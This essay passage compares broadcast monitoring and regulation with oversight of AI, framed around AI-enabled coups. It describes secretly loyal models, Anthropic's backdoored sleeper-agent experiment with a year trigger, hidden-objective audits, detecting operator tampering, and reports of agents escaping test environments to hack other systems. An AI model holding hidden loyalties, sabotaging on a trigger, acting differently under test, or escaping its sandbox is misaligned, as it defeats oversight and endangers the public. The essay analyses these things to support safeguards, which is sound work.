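The BBC began a monitoring service for the British government in 1939, and the United States set up its own in 1941. Linguists, including many refugees at the BBC, listened to foreign stations around the clock and transcribed or summarised what they heard.

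People who followed a station closely could notice a change of line at once because they knew the old one so well. In a report dated 6 December 1941, American analysts noted that Tokyo radio had become more hostile and had stopped appealing for peace. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. On 1 May 1945, German radio promised an important announcement and played a Bruckner symphony written partly in memory of Richard Wagner. Ernst Gombrich, an art historian who worked for the BBC's monitoring service, guessed that Hitler was dead before the station announced it. Bonnell and Freidin note that Soviet television used to replace its programmes with classical music and ballet when a leading official died, so viewers could take a broadcast of *Swan Lake* as a sign of a death.

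Monitoring could not reveal plans that a government kept off the air. The Tokyo broadcasts gave no hint of where Japan would attack. Monitoring also did not oblige anyone to act. In 1994 American officials considered jamming RTLM and decided against it, although anyone in range could hear its calls for murder and nobody could later claim that they were secret.

An AI model's answers are much harder to monitor than a broadcast, because foreign analysts have no single programme to transcribe. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. If an assistant stops helping people in one town to organise a strike, its users there cannot tell whether it still helps people in the next town.

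### How users noticed changes to Grok

Operators have already made hidden political changes to a chatbot that millions of people use. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things, including baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's hidden instructions without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning, California time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter checks and published Grok's instructions so that outsiders could see future changes.

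People discovered this without an audit because Grok was replying in public threads, where thousands of people could compare its answers, and the answers had nothing to do with the questions. In effect, Grok was broadcasting. A more careful operator would have changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, and only in private chats, where most people would have had nothing to compare their answer with.

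Another change to Grok, in February 2025, was less obvious. Somebody had instructed it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction in the reasoning that Grok displayed. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Without the displayed reasoning, users would have seen only an answer that left some sources out.

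Known cases are a biased sample, since the best-hidden changes are the least likely to be discovered. They still show that clumsy changes to a public chatbot can fail quickly. They are much weaker evidence about a government's private system, whose users might be a few hundred officials ordered not to discuss it.

### Secret loyalty

Anyone with access to an AI system's instructions can read them, and anyone who can change them can usually undo the change. A loyalty that developers have trained into the model is harder to find. A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent user or owner. Singular loyalty is open, so a parliament or a newspaper can object to it.

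Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, except that a few compromised systems could produce an entire workforce. Officials or foreign governments might plant such a loyalty, but Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the greatest danger. In its main scenario, a chief executive replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him, so no human engineer has to learn of his plan. He orders these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the army buys robots designed by these models. The robots pass the army's tests and serve normally until he wants to seize power.

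A broadcaster's staff could also have hidden loyalties, as the *Vremya* editors in effect did. But the secret police could investigate a disloyal editor's colleagues, past and perhaps paymaster, and each editor had to be recruited separately. A model's loyalty is a pattern among billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

Ordinary tests may miss hidden behaviour because a model can behave well until it meets a particular trigger. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. An army that tested its robots in exercises would have a similar problem if the trigger were a real order to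 move on the capital.

Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. They could search the data for examples that reward favouring one person, or the code for steps that nobody can explain. They could also put the model in simulated situations where its owner's interests conflict with those of a suspected beneficiary, and look for unusual activity inside the model. Forethought adds that a company's security should protect against its own senior executives, since they are the most likely culprits.

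Experiments suggest that auditors' access to a model greatly affects whether they can find a hidden objective. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue one and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers. Finding it was similar to finding a secret loyalty, though the model was not loyal to anyone. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. *AuditBench*, a set of test models released in 2026, includes some with secret loyalties that they deny when asked. How often auditors succeed with these models depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained.

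By late 2026, auditors could often find a secret loyalty that other researchers had planted in a model, particularly when they knew there was one to find. No method could show that a model had no secret loyalty. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. The people who control a model are also the best placed to audit it thoroughly, so outsiders depend on legal powers to inspect it.

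### Repeated questions, logs and spoken orders

In some ways, AI is easier to investigate than a human organisation. A Soviet censor would have become suspicious if someone had asked him the same question 1,000 times, changing one word each time. Liu and colleagues did something close to this with AI when they changed only the place names in a request, and they found a political boundary that no developer had announced.

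Repetition works best against changes that affect people at random. Suppose an operator alters one answer in 100, and a tester can recognise an altered answer. After 300 separate conversations, the chance of having met at least one is about 95 per cent:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the operator alters answers only for known activists or in one province, a tester outside the targeted group could ask 30,000 questions and find nothing. The operator might also recognise testers and give them unaltered answers. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an official emissions test, and was caught after researchers measured exhaust on the road. Testers of AI would likewise need to use ordinary people's accounts or persuade many users to share their conversations.

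AI systems can also record the instructions people give them. xAI could say almost to the minute when someone had changed Grok's instructions. By contrast, historians have never found a written order from Hitler to murder Europe's Jews, and they infer his role from speeches, diaries and what his subordinates did. At Józefów, Trapp gave the order aloud, and Browning had to reconstruct it from interrogations some 20 years later. Accounts still differ on who called off the attack in Leipzig, partly because so much depended on telephone calls. If a ruler ran his police through AI agents, investigators might one day be able to read every order he gave and see when he gave it. They could also question a saved copy of the model about cases that never came up.

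For any of this to happen, the logs have to survive, and the controller decides whether the system keeps them. A spoken order leaves no document, but the people who hear it are witnesses, as the surviving men of Battalion 101 were. An order to a machine may leave only a file. As the East German government collapsed, Stasi officers tried to destroy their records, but there were too many for the shredders, so they tore up much of the paper by hand. Citizens occupied the offices before the officers could finish, and about 16,000 sacks of scraps survived. One administrator could delete an AI system's logs in a few minutes.

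## Which ways of restraining broadcasting would work on AI

Democracies restrained broadcasters by dividing ownership, appointing independent supervisors, protecting staff who had professional duties of their own, and letting people listen to rival and foreign stations. Whether similar measures would restrain AI depends on why each one worked.

### Divided ownership and several suppliers

Divided ownership worked because each owner had a transmitter and its own reasons for choosing what to broadcast, so a politician who wanted to suppress a story had to persuade several companies. American regulators could keep ownership divided because every station needed exclusive use of a wavelength, which only the government could grant. John describes how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used this power to let local stations choose between rival networks' programmes and make more of their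 own. The FCC also ordered NBC to sell its second network, which became ABC, and the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's approach in 1943.

Licensing could also help a ruler. John writes that President Franklin Roosevelt expected kinder treatment from radio than from newspapers because the FCC had a power over stations that no agency had over the press.

AI developers don't need a wavelength, so governments don't automatically have this power over them. But a government can decide how it buys AI for its own use. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior officers, perhaps with a veto for judges.

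Having several suppliers restrains a ruler only if he needs more than one of them. Suppose three suppliers' models each have a 50 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order. The table shows the chance that the order goes through.

| Arrangement | Models decide independently | Models decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can carry out the order | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three must approve the order | 12.5% | 50% |

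If a ruler needs only one model to obey, extra suppliers help the ruler, much as the Pentagon could turn from Anthropic to OpenAI. Requiring several models to approve an order protects the public much better, but it is slow, and an army at war may not accept it.

Joint approval also requires the models to be independent, and models from different developers may not be. In Gilson (2026), *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, Andrew Hall describes asking AI models for voting advice in Japan. Every model recommended the Communist Party to users with left-of-centre views. The major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI models from accessing their articles, while the party's newspaper had left its archive open, so competing companies' models relied on the same source.

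Officials may also undo the diversity of AI systems by mostly using one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most of its personnel use the best one. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all its users at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A single national AI project would make such a failure more likely. Forethought accepts that such a project might improve security and reduce reckless competition, but thinks it would leave nobody outside the project with enough expertise to check its models.

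### Supervision and outside audits

Anyone with a receiver could check what a broadcaster aired. The FCC could demand documents, and a station that lost its licence had to close. The FCC did not need Bell's consent to investigate its telephone system, and according to John, that investigation produced thousands of pages of testimony and company papers that later helped justify a lawsuit against Bell.

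AI auditors need far more help from the companies they examine, because conversations are private and hidden behaviour may not show up in them. A test of what outsiders can achieve followed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the dangers from its own models. The report claimed, among other things, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was low. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users do not want, and someone could engineer this deliberately to give the model a secret loyalty.

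METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was most likely low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

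METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The episode shows that an outside body can publish unwelcome findings about a company that allows it to, but not what would have happened if METR had found evidence of a crime by the company's leaders.

Anthropic has since loosened its control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic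 can no longer veto what they publish. It can still remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR had fuller access for its next review, which also covered a different subject, the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger. Access to private data let outsiders question the company's own assessment.

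Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing government inspectors inside large banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that the company could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The October agreement, made after the paper was written, answers some of the worries about censorship. It does not answer the objection about authority, since Anthropic could still remove METR, whereas a bank cannot remove inspectors placed there by law.

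The European Commission has had legal authority of this kind since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and restrict their sale. It can also fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A national leader would find it hard to dismiss a supervisor in Brussels, much as he could not dismiss the managers of a foreign radio station.

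The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because AI agents had escaped from both companies' test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the robot army in Forethought's scenarios.

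Auditors of AI have one tool that supervisors of broadcasting never needed. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the numbers that make up the model. A court that kept its own copy of the fingerprint could check whether a ministry was still running the model that auditors had approved. This would detect later tampering, but not a loyalty that somebody had deliberately built into the model before the audit.

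### Professional independence and AI that obeys the law

The professional independence of broadcasting staff depended on employers being unable to control them fully. An owner could dismiss an editor but could not make him want to run a false story. Journalists also had reputations among their colleagues, could look for work elsewhere, and might have to answer in court for what they did.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a model whose duty to the law overrides its duty to its controller. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should refuse illegal orders. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and compares it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid the penalty. A henchman need not fear prison or a lawsuit for itself, so it would obey the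 law only when breaking it might get its controller into trouble.

Older proposals tried to translate a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read laws in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant statutes and court decisions, reason about how they apply, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would place duties directly on AI agents, and the government could give certain jobs only to agents that had proved reliable. Rules that bar people with some criminal convictions from the FBI and the armed forces are a precedent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want proof of reliability before an agent receives any government power.

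*Law-Following AI* describes a prisoner who needs a daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note and stops the medicine. Under American law the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and some states are immune from such lawsuits. Replacing the warden with an AI would therefore remove a legal restraint even if the AI behaved no worse.

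The proposal builds on an ordinary rule about employees and other agents. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, agents must still obey the law when they act for someone else, so their employers cannot simply pass illegal work to them. Laws written for people are harder to apply to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that many crimes depend on the offender's intent. Forethought adds that some steps towards a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal.

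A more serious problem is that rulers make laws. An AI that faithfully followed the Editors' Law in 1934 would have kept Jews off the register of journalists. O'Keefe and colleagues put most weight on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which are harder to change than a press law. That would help against a president who ordered an illegal arrest on his way to power, but much less once he controlled the legislature and the courts.

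Staff also restrained broadcasters by leaking, and Forethought suggests giving AI a similar role. AI systems in armies and AI companies could alert several independent people if someone asked for help with a coup. The alerts would have to be accurate enough that officials didn't learn to ignore them. A controller with enough access could switch the alerts off. He could also change the underlying rules, which is why Hall told Gilson that a document an AI company can rewrite at will "is not an effective safeguard".

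Law-following AI was still mainly a research subject in 2026. In May, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues called it only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

### Foreign stations and access to strong models

Governments had difficulty stopping foreign stations because the transmitters stood outside their territory and listening left no record at the station. Informers and neighbours could still report listeners, and a government could jam the signal, but it had to jam it in every region where it wanted to block reception.

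A foreign chatbot is easier to block than a foreign station because the user has to send questions as well as receive answers, so the government can cut the connection or look for people who use it. A downloaded model is more like a foreign station because it can run offline on a private computer. However, it has no information about events after its training unless someone provides more. A conscript in Algiers with such a model could have used it to find out what was in the French constitution about mutiny, but not whether de Gaulle had spoken that evening.

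Wide access to AI also gives people a tool of their own, whereas a radio receiver only let them listen. Hall imagines agents that help citizens deal with government offices and a "digital twin" that follows politics on each person's behalf. He argues that a small and often extreme minority can dominate a school board or a primary election because few other people have time to take part. Opposition parties, journalists and courts could use the same tools to read contracts, compare budgets or find patterns across arrests.

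Competition makes this more likely. A developer with many rivals has a reason to sell to the opposition as well as the government, and to publicise a competitor's political bias. It could also lose customers abroad if it becomes known for serving one ruler. But citizens benefit only if they can use a competing model that will help them. A government also usually has more computers than its opponents, and more data about its citizens than its opponents have about the government.

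Making every AI ability public could arm criminals and foreign enemies, so Forethought recommends different levels of access. It would share tools for political strategy and general intellectual work widely. Hacking tools would go first to people defending important systems, and several branches of government would oversee military research. Forethought mainly wants to prevent any one person from having sole access to a dangerous ability. Although the president would still control the soldiers, a parliament with strategic advice as good as the president's would be harder to outmanoeuvre.

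### How fast radio and AI moved

All these restraints take time to build. The table compares some dates for radio and for AI.

| Milestone | Radio | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial or mass service | 1920 in the United States, 1923 in Germany | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Rapid spread | From 25.4% of German households in 1933 to 57.1% in 1939 | 100 million ChatGPT users within two months |
| Dedicated regulator or law | US Federal Radio Commission, 1927 | EU AI Act in force, August 2024 |
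| Strong action or powers against the largest companies | Supreme Court upholds the FCC against NBC, 1943 | Commission gains powers to inspect, restrict and fine, August 2026 |

By these dates, institutions have responded to AI faster than they responded to radio. American regulators took 23 years from the start of commercial radio to win their case against NBC, while the European Commission gained its powers over AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. This is evidence that institutions can adapt, though gaining a power does not by itself restrain anyone. European lawmakers also had a head start, having worked on a draft since 2021.

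Comparing when people adopted each technology with when laws were passed leaves out how much the technology itself changed. Radio improved between 1927 and 1943, but a transmitter still did the same job, and what regulators had learned about it remained true. AI may do quite different work by the time rules written for it take effect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the speed of this change from three trends. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.5 times a year. Better methods had cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training were worth roughly another factor of three:

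4.5 × 3 × 3 ≈ 40

One estimate puts the combined growth in the inputs to AI models at more than thirtyfold a year. Growth in computing power has been uncertain in recent years, but even the low end of the cited range, 1.5 times a year, would give combined growth of 13.5 times a year. These figures measure what goes into a model, so they do not mean that AI became better at governing at the same rate. The best language models did improve, from barely coherent in 2019 to fluent at answering questions in early 2023.

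MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that does research to speed up technological progress as a whole, perhaps tenfold. In their example, if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions would not have sped up to match, because they would still have needed time to learn, argue and hold elections.

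Governments may already be struggling to keep up with a slower pace than that. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, which draws on New York Times reporting, describes their response that September as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

### The case that organisations will set the pace

The optimist's best reply is that the speed of invention matters less than it seems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society through the same slow steps as earlier technologies. They apply the word to electricity and the internet too, so it does not imply that AI is unimportant.

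Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into separate steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt them and then change how they work. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the language model as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as a product built on it. Each step has its own speed limit. A model may improve in months while an agency using it takes years to change its rules and retrain its staff, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. They expect people and organisations to keep control, with a growing share of human work consisting of supervising AI.

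On this view, a state that wanted to automate its ministries and army would have to solve thousands of practical problems while officials, courts, unions and voters watched. This would take years, giving institutions time to notice abuses and respond, as they did with radio. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures meant to stop a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

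Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If rulers cannot do without a human bureaucracy, they will still depend on human labour in some form.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument in November of that year, after AI had advanced a great deal. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They see a growing gap between AI's results on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading agents.

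Kapoor and colleagues do not expect existing institutions to cope unaided. They criticise people who treat today's organisations as fixed, and they call for serious reform. With new medicines, for example, clinical trials may slow progress more than drug discovery does. They argue that once that bottleneck is identified, someone still has to work out how to improve the trials. Their view gives little support to anyone who uses the radio precedent to argue for patience.

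*AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology's gradual early effects do not show that it will remain like earlier technologies. Organisations are also slow to adopt AI for reasons that may not apply to a ruler. A hospital is cautious because mistakes harm patients and lead to lawsuits. A police chief who does not mind arresting innocent people can tolerate a much worse system, as the 20-second checks on Lavender's targets suggest. A ruler may also need to automate only a few agencies rather than transform the whole economy, and he can order them to hurry.

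While those agencies are being automated, they are still full of people who can obstruct him. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore protects the public while it lasts, but someone other than the public may decide to end it.

### Why some safeguards may have to come first

The fairness doctrine, which required American radio stations to air a range of views, dates from 1949, almost 30 years after commercial broadcasting began. The delay was tolerable because running a station did not give its owner an army or a civil service, so voters, listeners and staff kept their influence in the meantime.

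Forethought argues that safeguards against AI-enabled coups, by contrast, have to be in place by the time AI can seriously help a coup. A rule restrains a ruler only if someone can penalize him for breaking it, and people he has already replaced with machines have little to bargain with. Forethought compares this to oil-rich countries, whose governments often depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position.

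*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) applies the same reasoning to law in general, calling it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. It notes that society has not rejected autonomous agents, despite an earlier prediction that it would do so until someone could make them credibly safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, such as those to share power after AI surpasses people, are possible only before that happens. People accept limits more readily when they don't yet know who will benefit from breaking them.

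Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on his way to seizing power, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, for example, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how heavily it can punish the supplier. Other safeguards might work by removing temptation, because some leaders would take power if they already had the chance but would not spend years creating one.

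Acting first also has drawbacks. Nobody knows exactly what the dangerous systems will look like, and a rule written too early may block useful work or give the state powers that a later ruler misuses. Forethought itself warns that overcautious rules are easier to remove because they are so burdensome. The case for acting first is also weaker for jobs that AI cannot yet do. As long as an army needs human soldiers, they can still refuse orders under rules written late.

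The best measures to adopt early are therefore those that would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A parliament can make joint approval and outside inspection conditions of buying military AI while it still controls the budget and human officers still command the troops. If it waits until the machines are in service, it will have to ask the person who controls them to accept the conditions.
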